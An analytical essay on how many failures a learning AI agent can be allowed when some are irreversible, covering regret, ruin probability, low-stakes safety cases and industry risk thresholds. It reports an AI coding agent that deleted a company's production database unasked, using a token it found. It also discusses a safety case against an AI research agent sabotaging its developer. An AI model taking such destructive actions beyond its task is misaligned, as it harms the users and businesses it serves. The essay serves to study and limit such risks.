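# How many failures can a learning AI system be allowed when some cannot be undone?

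## What a failure budget is, and what regret and ruin mean

A failure budget is the total loss, or the number of failures, that a system may cause before it must stop. An AI system that learns by acting needs one because it makes mistakes while it learns, and nobody can list them in advance. Most of the mathematics of learning concerns how quickly mistakes become rare, which is the right thing to study as long as someone can repair each mistake. When a mistake may be permanent, we should instead study the probability that a permanent one ever happens.

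Suppose an AI agent does 1,000,000 database maintenance tasks a year. It rebuilds indexes, archives old records and deletes data nobody needs. Most of its failures take minutes or hours to repair, but a few destroy data permanently. How many failures can it be allowed while it learns?

Something similar happened in April 2026, when an AI coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which supplies software to car rental businesses. Railway, the cloud host that held the data, gives its account in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. While trying to fix an unrelated problem, the agent found an access token on the user's machine and called a deletion command that ran immediately, with no undo. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. According to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), Railway's first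 messages indicated that it could not recover the data or any backups. Within the week it had restored the data, apparently in full, so a failure that looked irreversible on the first day turned out to be repairable.

### The terms, with numbers

Each task counts as one decision, so there are T = 1,000,000 decisions in a year. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every situation. For example, a policy might include archiving the oldest logs when a disk is more than 90% full. A learning agent revises its policy as results come in.

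A constraint violation is an action or episode (a bounded run of actions) that breaks a stated safety limit. Suppose the company forbids deleting any table that lacks a backup less than 24 hours old. If the agent deletes 40 such tables in the year, the violation count, V_T, is 40, even if nobody needed any of them.

Regret measures how much worse a learner does than a reference policy over the same period. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026), a monograph on learning from rewards by trial and error, defines it as the total reward an optimal policy would have earned minus the total the learner earned. The reference can be more modest, such as an experienced administrator. If the administrator would fail on 200 of the million tasks and the agent fails on 1,200, the regret is 1,000 failures. That figure excludes the administrator's own 200 failures,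 so anyone who derives a budget from it has to add them back.

Regret is sublinear when it grows more slowly than the number of decisions, T, so that the average regret per decision goes to zero. Typically, it grows with the square root of T. A regret of exactly √T comes to 1,000 failures over a million decisions, or 0.1% of them. Over 100 million decisions, the total rises tenfold to 10,000 failures, while the average falls tenfold to 0.01%.

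The failure budget, B, limits the total harm from failures. Suppose it is 500 hours of repair work a year, and the average failure takes half an hour to repair. The agent's 1,200 failures then need 600 hours. Spread evenly, they use up the budget around the end of October, or sooner if they cluster in the early months, as a learner's failures tend to.

Ruin is the first moment when the account falls to zero or below, or the first irreversible catastrophe. The account may also earn a steady income, as an insurer's does. The ruin probability is the chance that ruin happens within a stated period. This probability depends on the length of the period. A 1% chance of ruin each year becomes a 9.6% chance over ten years.

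### Why learners explore, and what makes it safe in theory

An agent that has rebuilt indexes one way 500 times can estimate roughly how often that method fails, but it has no data on a method it has never run, which may be better. In online learning, the learner's only data come from its own actions. Chen and colleagues explain that it must therefore balance exploration (acting to gather information) against exploitation (acting on the information it already has).

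A common approach is optimism, which Osband and Van Roy (2016) describe in *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes*. An optimistic algorithm keeps every model of the environment that is plausible given the data, finds the most favourable one, and follows the policy that is best in it. Many models remain plausible for an untried action, and some of them predict high rewards, so the algorithm keeps choosing that action until the data show otherwise.

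Learning by exploration works well if every mistake is repairable. Otherwise, it can lead the system into traps, meaning states whose damage no later action can make up for. Kosoy (2019) points out in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* that algorithms designed for sublinear regret across a broad enough class of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) similarly notes that most physical systems would break before any reasonable amount of exploration had taken place.

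The guarantees depend on the assumption that the learner can always recover. In the simplest version, the environment resets to a starting condition after each episode of, say, 50 actions, so a mistake can spoil at most 50 actions.

Zamir, Zurek and Chen (2026) note in *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* that, without resets, sublinear regret requires some assumption about the structure of the environment. A standard choice is to assume a communicating environment, in which every state can be reached from every other under some policy. The diameter D then measures how hard it is to get back. It is the expected number of steps on the best route between the two states that are hardest to connect. In the worst case, regret is at least of order √(DSAT), where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. If recovery takes 100 times as long, this lower bound rises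 tenfold. If one state has no way back, D is infinite and a guarantee stated in terms of D is vacuous.

The definition of regret can also contain this assumption. Some theorists compare the learner with the best it could do from its current state. Zamir and colleagues use such a measure, called γ-regret, partly because it permits sublinear bounds without any assumption about structure. Where the environment is communicating, they convert it into a bound on ordinary regret. The measure is fine as a mathematical tool but nearly worthless as a safety guarantee. If the agent destroys the only copy of the data during task 10, then does the remaining 999,990 tasks as well as anyone could without the data, its regret on this measure stays small.

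*REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) tested how much resets can hide permanent failures. A simulated robot arm learned to push an object across a table, and it could not retrieve an object that fell off. As the experimenters moved the goal closer to the edge, the share of test runs that ended permanently stuck rose from 10% to 95% for learners without resets and stayed at zero for learners with them. The experimenters then put a shelf just below the edge, within the arm's reach. Objects left the table as often as before, but no run ended stuck, so the difference came from the environment and not from the learners' skill. The experiment simulates one kind of accident, but the database agent is in the same position as the arm without a shelf or resets, because nobody resets a live company every 50 tasks.

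### Heaven or Hell

Suppose that in its first task the agent must choose between two commands it has never used. One leads to a reward of 1 on every later task. The other leads to a reward of 0 on every later task, whatever the agent does afterwards. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) credits the example to work by Hutter from 2005.

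No learner can guarantee a good result here. To see why, let p be the probability that the learner picks the first command. The learner has no data yet, so p is the same whichever command is the good one.

- If the first command is good, the learner goes wrong with probability 1 − p, and its expected regret is (1 − p)T.
- If the second command is good, its expected regret is pT.

The two figures add up to T, so at least one of them is T/2 or more. For the database agent, T/2 is 500,000 tasks' worth of reward. Osband and Van Roy give the same figure, stating that no algorithm has an expected regret below T/2 when both actions are equally likely to be right. This limit holds because the informative observation arrives only after the choice can no longer be changed.

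A learner with a known safe option can rule out ruin by never trying unknown commands, but it cannot also guarantee that it will do nearly as well as the best policy. Suppose the agent has a third command that it knows to be safe and that earns 0.6 per task. If the agent always uses this command, it is certain to stay out of Hell. But if one of the untried commands leads to Heaven, the agent forgoes 0.4 per task, or 400,000 over the year, and that regret grows in proportion to T.

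To achieve both, the learner needs help from outside its own trials. Kosoy names two sources: a formal specification of what people already know about the environment, or a person who stays in the loop, such as a mentor the learner can ask what to do.

A similar difficulty arises well beyond toy problems, as Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They consider an agent guaranteed to eventually behave optimally in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. Such an agent has to keep trying everything. If the true environment offers no way to get near-maximal reward forever, then with probability 1 the agent is eventually either destroyed or incapacitated, meaning that it can no longer reach even destruction. The theorem gives no time scale, so it yields no figure for one year of database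 work, and it does not cover agents with a narrower guarantee. It is still a reason not to require optimality in every environment from a system that can break things.

### A small average loss and a small chance of ruin

Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, describe a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps but goes through a crowd, where the robot has a 1% chance per trip of being destroyed by someone. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip and the safe route 80, but a robot that always takes the direct route has only a 37% chance of surviving 100 trips.

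Part of the trouble is that the sum omits the deliveries lost when a robot is destroyed. Once they are included, the safe route has the higher expected total from the 23rd trip on, so in this case averaging over the whole future gives the right answer.

The average outcome does not always describe what a single agent is likely to experience. In another of their examples, an agent bets all its wealth on each toss of a fair coin, gaining 50% on heads and losing 40% on tails. Its expected wealth grows by 5% a round, so a starting stake of 100 units becomes about 13,150 on average after 100 rounds. But an agent that sees 50 heads and 50 tails, the most likely count, is left with about half a unit. The average is high because of a few extremely lucky runs, and a company with one database gets only one run.

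A guarantee against ruin therefore needs a different form. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, let the payoff at each step be the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened before. Standard theory adds payoffs up. They multiply them, because the product is the chance of getting through the whole period:

P(no catastrophe in T decisions) = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − h_T)

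Here h_t is the hazard, the chance of catastrophe at decision t given that none has happened before. Because each hazard is conditional, the formula holds even when the risks at different decisions depend on one another.

If the database agent has a hazard of one in a million per task, 99.9999% of its tasks pass without catastrophe, but the chance of at least one catastrophe over a million tasks is 63%. If it does a million tasks a year, keeping that chance to 1% a year requires a hazard of about one in 100 million per task.

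The probability of ruin can rise even as the average hazard per task falls. Suppose the average hazard is one in 100,000 over a run of 10,000 tasks, and one in a million over a run of 1,000,000. The average falls tenfold, but the probability of ruin rises from just under 10% to 63%. A sublinear regret guarantee allows this because total regret can keep growing as long as the average goes to zero. Plaut and colleagues ask for subconstant regret, where the total itself goes to zero as the planned number of decisions grows. But regret still measures only the gap between the learner and the mentor who serves as the reference, so if the mentor runs a 2% risk of catastrophe, a learner that matches the mentor perfectly runs the same risk.

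A guarantee of low regret does not imply a low risk of ruin, or vice versa. The agent that sticks to its known safe command has no risk of ruin, but its regret grows linearly. An agent with excellent average performance may still be more likely than not to lose the database within the year. A supplier's evidence of low average loss therefore doesn't show that a system will stay within its failure budget.

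Whoever sets the limit has to take the steps in order, since most of them need a result from an earlier one. The first step is to separate failures that can be undone from those that cannot. The second is to choose the highest tolerable probability of ruin, ε, and the period it covers. The insurers' model of a running account then gives the failure budget, B. The next questions depend on B: whether a learning algorithm's guarantee, on regret or on constraint violations, keeps the agent within it, and how the agent should use the failures it is allowed. If even one irreversible failure is too many, the agent needs a mentor. The hazard has to be estimated before the agent is used and monitored during use. The last step is to set aside reserves in case the estimate is wrong, including reserves that many agents share.

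## Sorting failures by whether they can be undone

Deleting a table may cost the company ten minutes or its whole business, depending on what copies exist and who can reach them. A useful list of failures therefore includes the circumstances. "Deletes a table backed up last night" and "deletes the only copy of a table" are different kinds of failure, and each kind goes into one of three classes:

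- **Reversible at bounded cost:** the company can restore the earlier state and knows the most that this could cost.
- **Repairable only in part:** a repair or a payment makes up for some of the loss.
- **Irreversible:** no later action, repair or payment restores what matters.

*Task-State Governance* (2026), which concerns agents that operate ordinary apps, uses nearly the same split. It classes clearing a draft text field as reversible and completing a financial settlement as irreversible. *Revisable by Design* (2026) traces the idea to database research of the 1980s, and counts an action as irreversible if compensation is impossible or prohibitively expensive. Including expense is sensible, because a company can't undo a failure if it can't afford the repair.

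### A sorting procedure

1. List every effect of the failure, including anything that has left the company, such as an email or a payment. The worst effect decides the class.
2. Check whether exact restoration is possible. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three requirements: a full record of the earlier state exists, the operator can write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the changed state.
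3. If all three hold, work out the most that restoration could cost, including any later work it would erase. If this is below a ceiling fixed in advance, the failure is reversible at bounded cost.
4. Otherwise, ask what a repair or a payment would restore. If the company could survive the rest of the loss, the failure is repairable only in part. Write down what stays lost, because someone will have to price it or insure it.
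5. Put everything else in the irreversible class, including every failure that nobody has examined yet.

For the database agent, a badly built index is reversible because the agent can rebuild it in 20 minutes. If the agent deletes a table at 5 p.m. and the last backup ran at midnight, the backup won't include that day's orders, though payment records may help recover some of them. If it emails the customer table to a stranger, the failure is irreversible no matter how good the backups are.

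In the third step, it is easy to forget work done after the agent's action. Waghmare and Sufi let an agent edit a file, had a second writer change the same file, and then restored the agent's starting copy. This returned the file exactly to its earlier state but erased the second writer's changes. Similarly, dropping a table that an agent created by mistake can make a database look as it did before, but also erase a row that a colleague has since added.

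A backup should move a failure into a milder class only if the software confirms, before the agent acts, that the backup exists. Waghmare and Sufi build this rule into their classifier, which also gives the most severe rating to any command it does not recognise.

People will disagree about how to classify failures. When one of the two authors reviewed 148 draft ratings in their registry of agent tools, 75 of the reviewer's ratings matched the draft, 67 were more severe and six were milder. The reviewer mostly approved ratings that an AI had proposed, so this isn't a clean measure of human disagreement. Still, the differences are a good reason to have two people sort the list separately and to keep the more severe rating wherever they disagree.

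### Recovery budgets

The third step needs a maximum cost for restoration. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) defines two such figures for actions with uncertain results. Each possible result has a lowest-cost successful way back, and the weak reversal budget is the highest of these costs. The strong reversal budget is the most that recovery can cost if everything that can go wrong does.

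Their example is a shopping agent. Adding an item to the cart has a strong budget of 1, because one further step undoes it whether or not the item was available. Placing an order is harder to undo. If the item has shipped, the agent must return it (cost 10), search for it again (1) and put it back in the cart (1), so the weak budget is 12. But the item may sell out just as the agent adds it, forcing another search. This can happen any number of times, so although recovery eventually succeeds, its cost has no upper limit. Canonaco and colleagues suggest that an agent should ask a human before it takes an action without an acceptable strong budget.

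Their model contains no probabilities, but adding them lets a company use a less demanding ceiling. Suppose each attempt to put the item back succeeds half the time, independently of the others. Recovery then costs more than 30 only if the first ten attempts all fail, which happens about once in 1,000 recoveries. A company might reasonably treat 30 as the ceiling, as long as it counts the rare overruns against its failure budget.

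Canonaco and colleagues also tried their tests on 1,871 actions from 20 standard planning problems. They found a finite worst-case recovery cost for 383 actions, and guaranteed recovery without a cost limit for 506, of which 504 came from a single problem. Another 158 were irreversible. The tests could not classify 813 actions (43%), even though the problems are small and artificial, with fully specified rules. The unclassified share will probably be larger for a live database, so the default in the fifth step matters a great deal.

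### What PocketOS lost

The PocketOS deletion is a good case to practise on because the company's founder, Crane, described the losses while the data was still missing. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Crane writes that the deletion took nine seconds and that the newest usable backup was three months old. On the Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

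The next day, Crane reached Railway's chief executive, who had the data restored within 30 minutes (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, ABC News). The recovery changed whether some of the losses counted as reversible, but not others.

| Loss | While the data was missing | After the recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Three months of bookings and sign-ups | Repairable only in part | Reversible |
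| New customers still billed but missing from the database | Reversible, with weeks of work | Reversible |
| Staff time spent on emergency work | Repairable only in part | Repairable only in part |
| Disrupted car collections on the Saturday | Repairable only in part | Repairable only in part |

The last two losses stay in the middle class because money can cover the wages and refunds but can't restore the Saturday people lost.

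Given what PocketOS could know beforehand, it should have classified the loss of three months of data as repairable only in part at best. Railway's documentation warns that wiping a volume (the disk that holds the database) deletes all of its backups. Railway also kept disaster backups at another site, as Abdelwahab explains, but PocketOS could not restore those itself, so the second requirement for exact restoration was not met. The rescue was good luck, which people shouldn't count on when they set a limit on failures.

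Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that wiped a finished season from a production server. If no copy survives, editors can cut the season again, but they can't recover the months they spent on the first edit.

### Planners that see only the average outcome

People can sort failures by whether they can be undone to see which ones to fear. An agent that plans ahead also has to notice those failures in its own predictions, and a common prediction method hides them.

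*Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) studies planners that use a learned model to predict the result of each possible plan. Developers often train such models to minimise squared error, which leads the model to predict the average of the possible results. Suppose a clean-up command leaves a table intact 99 times in 100 and destroys it once. The model then predicts a table that is 99% intact, a result that looks harmless but never occurs. Because the destroyed table never appears in the predictions, the planner can avoid it only by accident.

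Their remedy samples eight possible futures for each plan and scores each by the time needed to reach the goal. If the goal becomes unreachable, the score is the whole length of the episode. On four tasks where an irreversible accident was the main obstacle, the full method succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 70% when it used a single predicted future. The single-future version still did worse when it searched through 20 times as many plans. The full method did much worse at pushing and carrying objects, where the underlying model planned poorly even without the hazard.

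In those experiments, crossing the hazard typically failed half the time, so eight samples would almost always include a failure. A failure that occurs once in 1,000 attempts has only a 0.8% chance of appearing among eight samples, and the database agent's worst failures are likely to be even rarer.

The remedy still minimises an average. In one of the paper's examples, an agent can cross thin ice in 10 steps or walk around it in 20. If it falls through, it loses the whole 50-step episode. With a 50% chance of falling, crossing takes 30 steps on average, so the agent walks around. But with a chance p of falling, the average is 10 + 40p, which is below 20 whenever p is below 25%, so the planner would accept a 24% chance of permanent failure to save ten steps.

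### The low-stakes condition

If every failure were small and reversible, it would be enough for a system to perform well on average. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made this precise in 2021 by defining a low-stakes setting, where no small number of decisions matters much. The developers keep retraining the system on the decisions it has faced, which corrects recurring mistakes before they do serious damage.

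In the condition, ρ is the largest loss that any single decision can cause if the system behaves well afterwards, and k is the retraining delay, measured in decisions. The goal is for the system's total result over T decisions to stay within order ρk√T of what an aligned model (one that does what its developers intend) would achieve. "Order" means up to a constant factor, which the examples below take as 1.

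Suppose ρ = 1, k = 1,000 and T = 100,000,000. The square root of T is 10,000, so the bound is 1 × 1,000 × 10,000 = 10,000,000. The system can lose at most 1 per decision, or 100,000,000 in total, so the bound is 10% of the largest possible loss.

The bound is much less useful over short periods. With the same ρ and k, the bound for the database agent's first 1,000,000 tasks is 1,000,000, the most it could lose. The bound is below the worst case only when T exceeds k². To limit the first year's loss to a tenth of the worst case, k would have to fall to 100 tasks, which is less than an hour of the agent's work.

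Now suppose one decision can lose 1,000,000,000, while each of the others can still lose at most 1. Since ρ is the largest possible loss, this one decision sets ρ for the whole calculation, and the bound becomes 10,000,000,000,000,000. That would permit ten million of the billion-sized losses. A single one is ten times as large as everything the other decisions could lose together, so the bound gives no useful limit. Retraining doesn't help, since it begins after the loss.

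Lowering ρ is often easier than improving the learner. After the PocketOS incident, Railway changed its interface so that every deletion can be undone for 48 hours. A similar change would turn many of the database agent's deletions into small losses, if somebody notices the mistake in time. At 1,000,000 tasks a year, the agent does about 5,500 tasks in 48 hours.

### A safety case that relies on low stakes

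A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, relies on Christiano's condition by name. It considers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. Training by debate, in which two AI systems argue and a judge rewards the winner, is supposed to keep the agent's error rate low, with continued training during use to keep it there.

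The last step relies on low stakes to argue that the remaining errors can't add up to a disaster. The agent works in an offline data centre, which the developers reset after each run of, say, 12 hours. Buhl and colleagues assume that every error is as harmful as possible, and argue that successful sabotage would still need some number Z of bad actions, more than the agent could take in one run.

Suppose a run has 10,000 actions and an error rate of 0.1%, so the agent makes ten errors on average. If Z is 25 and errors are independent, the chance of at least 25 errors is about 1 in 20,000. If errors can cluster, as they might in a system that is trying to cause harm, we can conclude from the average only that the chance is at most 40%. If Z is 1, sabotage is nearly certain. The case therefore depends on Z being large and on errors not clustering, and each needs its own evidence.

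Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the argument fails by definition in high-stakes settings, and that the most dangerous superhuman systems probably won't meet the low-stakes condition. One idea they offer for such systems is to check candidate actions before the agent carries them out. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) raises the separate concern that honest debaters can still disclose information they shouldn't through the transcript. Resetting a data centre can't undo such a disclosure once people have read it.

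### Many small harms

Low stakes do not make a system safe. Christiano warns that a situation can deteriorate through thousands of tiny changes, none of which humans understand. Retraining corrects only errors that the training signal penalizes.

Buhl and colleagues extend the formula to a system that still makes mistakes in a fraction e of cases after training. The bound becomes ρk√T + ρeT. The second term grows in proportion to the number of decisions, T, however quickly the developers retrain. With e = 1%, ρ = 1 and T = 100,000,000, it adds 1,000,000 to the bound. The two terms are equal at ten billion decisions, and the second is larger after that.

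Such errors are most likely where people cannot easily check the work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI systems doing alignment research would make more systematic, undetected errors than human researchers do, because people can approve such work even when it is wrong.

The database agent could do the same with simpler work. It might round timestamps to the nearest day whenever it archives a table. The company could undo each of these trivial changes from a backup. But if backups expire after 30 days and nobody looks at the archive for a year, the company loses the order of events in 11 months of records. A year of rounded tables therefore belongs in the irreversible class, even though a single one belongs in the reversible class. Whoever sorts the failures should consider what each small one would add up to if it happened every time and nobody noticed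 until the last backup had expired.

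## Setting the highest tolerable probability of ruin

Once the company knows which failures it can't undo, it has to set the highest probability of such a failure it will tolerate, called the tolerable ruin probability, ε. It can't choose zero, because human administrators also destroy databases now and then, and removing the agent would only bring their risk back. The company also has to specify whether a figure like 0.5% applies to an action, a year, one system or a whole fleet, because the figure is meaningless otherwise.

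### Converting between units

If the hazard p is the same in every period, the ruin probability over n periods is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The same formula gives the chance that at least one of n independent systems fails. When np is small, this probability is close to np.

| Limit as stated | Exposure | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% per firm per year | 1 firm, 20 years | 9.5% chance of ruin |
| 0.5% per firm per year | 100 independent firms, 1 year | 39% chance that at least one is ruined |
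| 1 failure per billion hours | 10,000,000 agents running all year | About 88 failures a year |

A single agent that fails once per billion hours would run for about 114,000 years between failures on average. But ten million such agents running continuously would together accumulate 87.6 billion hours and about 88 failures a year.

The 39% figure assumes that the firms fail independently. If all 100 firms rely on the same model and can only fail together, the chance of any failure in a year drops to 0.5%, but a failure would hit all 100. The expected number of failures is 0.5 a year in both cases, so a regulator can't tell from the average alone which situation it faces.

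For the database agent, a limit of 0.5% a year (the figure EU rules set for an insurer's risk of insolvency) allows a hazard of about one in 200 million per task. If the workload doubles and the hazard per task stays the same, the yearly risk doubles to 1%. A company that sets its limit per task will therefore accept more yearly risk, without deciding to, as it uses the agent more.

A limit also needs a list of the accidents it covers. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of US rocket launches, where regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which left the total about the same. If they had applied the old number to all three combined, the rule would have become three times as strict.

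### How other industries chose their numbers

In 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) said it intended to provide reasonable assurance that no US plant would have a severe core damage accident, but it set no numerical goal. One commissioner suggested a limit of one in 10,000 per reactor-year in a separate opinion, and the Commission's advisory committee on reactor safeguards proposed the same figure in 1987 (NRC, 1997).

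The number never became a full safety goal. The committee recommended making it one in 1996, according to a later NRC paper. The paper also records the principle that safety goals should guide rules in general and not decide individual licences. In June 2000, the NRC's commissioners declined to adopt even a qualitative goal of preventing core damage.

The limit also fits poorly with the original intention. If a hundred reactors each ran exactly at the limit for 40 years, there would be a 33% chance of at least one core damage accident, which is hardly reasonable assurance that none will happen. Plants may run well below the limit, but a limit per reactor can't replace a limit for the whole country.

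Koessler and colleagues report that in US aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. This is about 11 times stricter than the nuclear figure per hour of operation, and about 33 times stricter per year for an aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year. Neither comparison shows which industry is more cautious, because core damage and a plane crash do different amounts of harm.

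British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between those limits, the general British approach is that an operator must keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. Critics say this approach is vague and encourages too much caution.

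Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators had copied such figures from other industries or countries. Some had looked at the risks people already accept, such as those of driving, and few had systematically weighed costs against benefits. Copying has produced some agreement on the acceptable risk to one individual, which many regulators set at one in a million per year. Regulators agree much less about large accidents. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable probability ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year, a factor of 100,000. Someone setting a limit for an AI system can learn from these industries how to write one, but would be unwise to copy their numbers.

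### What AI companies have published

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and none gave a probability for a stated severity of harm. Some did define the harm. xAI set it at more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of misuse, and OpenAI set it at death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. These figures don't show whether either company would accept a 1% chance of such a disaster or only one in a million.

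Later documents have not filled the gap. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to meet the requirements of Californian law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its definition of severe harm includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of most of the risks the framework covers, adds safety margins, and deploys a model only if the remaining risk is within "acceptable levels", which it does not quantify. The framework is OpenAI's public summary under the EU code, so the code apparently does not require companies to publish a probability.

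OpenAI's main safety policy requires stronger safeguards once a model can do certain things. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) calls for safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. That level describes what the model can do and doesn't specify how likely a disaster is. OpenAI was already rewriting the policy in August, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

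Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends a "strong argument" as the standard for the industry, for example an argument that users won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic (2026) says its regular Risk Reports quantify risk across all its deployed models. But the policy's rules for those reports set no probability above which the company must stop, and instead call for an explanation of whether the benefits justify the risk.

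Anthropic's earlier commitment was firmer. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company had promised to pause if it couldn't adequately protect its models before they reached the next level of capability. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for all developers. It argues that if one careful developer pauses while the others continue, the least careful will set the pace.

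Measuring a company's risk against what it expects from competitors addresses a real problem, but Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies do this, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Suppose ten companies each add 0.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe. Each can truthfully call its own share small, but together they add about 2% a year, or about 33% over 20 years. Anthropic does require its board and an independent trust to approve any decision that relies heavily on a comparison with competitors.

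Koessler and colleagues recommend that a company choose a maximum probability of ruin in advance, so that it can't decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. They recommend this even though they concede that estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to decide anything by themselves. It is also unclear whether anyone can verify such a limit. They suggest that the company then use the probability to set limits on capabilities, which it can test more easily.

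The database company could do something similar with permissions. Suppose it accepts a 0.5% chance of ruin a year, and estimates that one deletion in 10 million destroys the only copy of something vital. At 100,000 deletions a year, the risk is about 1%. The company can meet its limit by allowing the agent at most 50,000 deletions a year without human approval. Deletions are easy to count, but if the estimate is too low, the actual risk could exceed 0.5%.

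### Expected benefit and the cost of delay

One way to choose ε is to compare what the company gains from the agent with what it could lose. If the agent saves $200,000 a year and ruin would cost $20 million, including lost future profits and harm to customers, the agent breaks even at a ruin probability of 1% a year.

Delay costs money as well. If three more months of testing would cut the risk from 1% to 0.5%, the company would give up $50,000 of savings once and avoid an expected loss of $100,000 every year, so it should test. If another six months would only bring the risk down to 0.4%, the company would give up $100,000 to avoid an expected loss of $20,000 a year, and it might reasonably stop at 0.5%.

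The result depends on whose losses the calculation includes. If the company has underestimated the harm to its customers and the true cost of ruin is $100 million, the agent breaks even at a 0.2% probability of ruin, so a limit of 0.5% is too high. Companies have an incentive to leave out other people's losses, which is one reason to agree with Koessler and colleagues that regulators have the best claim to set limits for frontier AI.

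### The objection that ruin cannot be averaged

Nassim Taleb, a writer on risk and a former trader, and several co-authors reject this kind of arithmetic for ruin. A gain can offset a loss only for someone who survives to collect it, and ruin becomes nearly certain when any fixed chance of it is repeated for long enough. At 0.5% a year, the chance of ruin passes 99% after about 920 years. That hardly matters to a company with a database, but it matters a good deal for the harm Taleb and his co-authors have in mind, which could spread through a whole society or ecosystem.

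Repeating a fixed risk eventually makes ruin almost certain, but a risk can fall. If the annual risk starts at 0.5% and halves every year, the chance of ruin over all future time stays below 1%. The argument from repetition is therefore a strong reason to demand that risk keep falling, but a weaker reason to demand that it start at zero.

Treating ruin as infinitely bad doesn't help either. The company's human administrators might also destroy the database, so both options would have an infinite expected loss, even if one carried a risk of one in a million and the other a risk of one in two. The company would still have to compare the probabilities to choose between them.

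Proponents of ergodicity economics recommend a more precise rule, which is to maximise the long-run growth of one agent's wealth instead of the average across many imagined agents. An agent following this rule would correctly refuse the coin toss that Baumann and colleagues describe, in which average wealth grows while almost everyone goes broke. But the agent would also refuse any bet that carried a chance of losing everything, however small. A person with $10,000 would have to turn down a 99.9% chance of $10 million if the other 0.1% meant losing the $10,000. Most people would take that bet, and I think we should distrust a rule that forbids it.

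Simple averaging fails in the opposite direction. Imagine a repeated gamble with a 51% chance of doubling everything of value and a 49% chance of destroying it. The expected value rises by 2% each time, so someone who only maximises expected value keeps accepting. After ten rounds, the expected value is up by 22%, and the chance that anything is left is about 0.1%. Defenders of expected value reply that each doubling should count for less than the one before. On that assumption the calculation rejects the gamble, but the answer depends on how quickly the value of further gains declines, which people disagree about.

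The break-even calculation is good enough for one company's database, provided that it counts everyone's losses. It is much less reliable when the possible loss includes everything the gains were meant to improve, because small errors in the estimates can then reverse the answer. A fixed ceiling is safer in that case. The two British lines already combine the approaches, since the operator weighs costs below the upper line but can't use them to justify a risk above it.

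### Whether preventing small failures leads to larger ones

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne also argue, in *AI Safety*, that safety measures may make ruin worse. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. At four feet up, she asks for chalk. The chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall, so it would be wrong to give it to her. Similarly, they argue, we should expect safety measures to do harm if a serious failure is certain, failures get worse as AI becomes more powerful, and the measures postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful.

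The database agent could follow this pattern. Suppose that without guardrails it soon destroys one database, and the company withdraws it. With guardrails it works well for two years, so the company gives it access to 40 databases, and it then has a probability p of destroying them all. The guardrails increase the expected loss if 40p is more than 1, which means p is above 2.5%. So the argument holds even if failure isn't certain, as long as the damage grows by a larger factor than the probability falls.

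Cappelen and colleagues expect this of powerful AI because safety measures depend on fallible people and devices, and each step towards perfection is harder than the last, whereas causing damage takes no precision. This is a serious worry if nobody can limit the damage, but the database company can limit it by restricting how many databases the agent may touch. If the limit is five databases instead of 40, the guardrails are worthwhile as long as p is below 20%.

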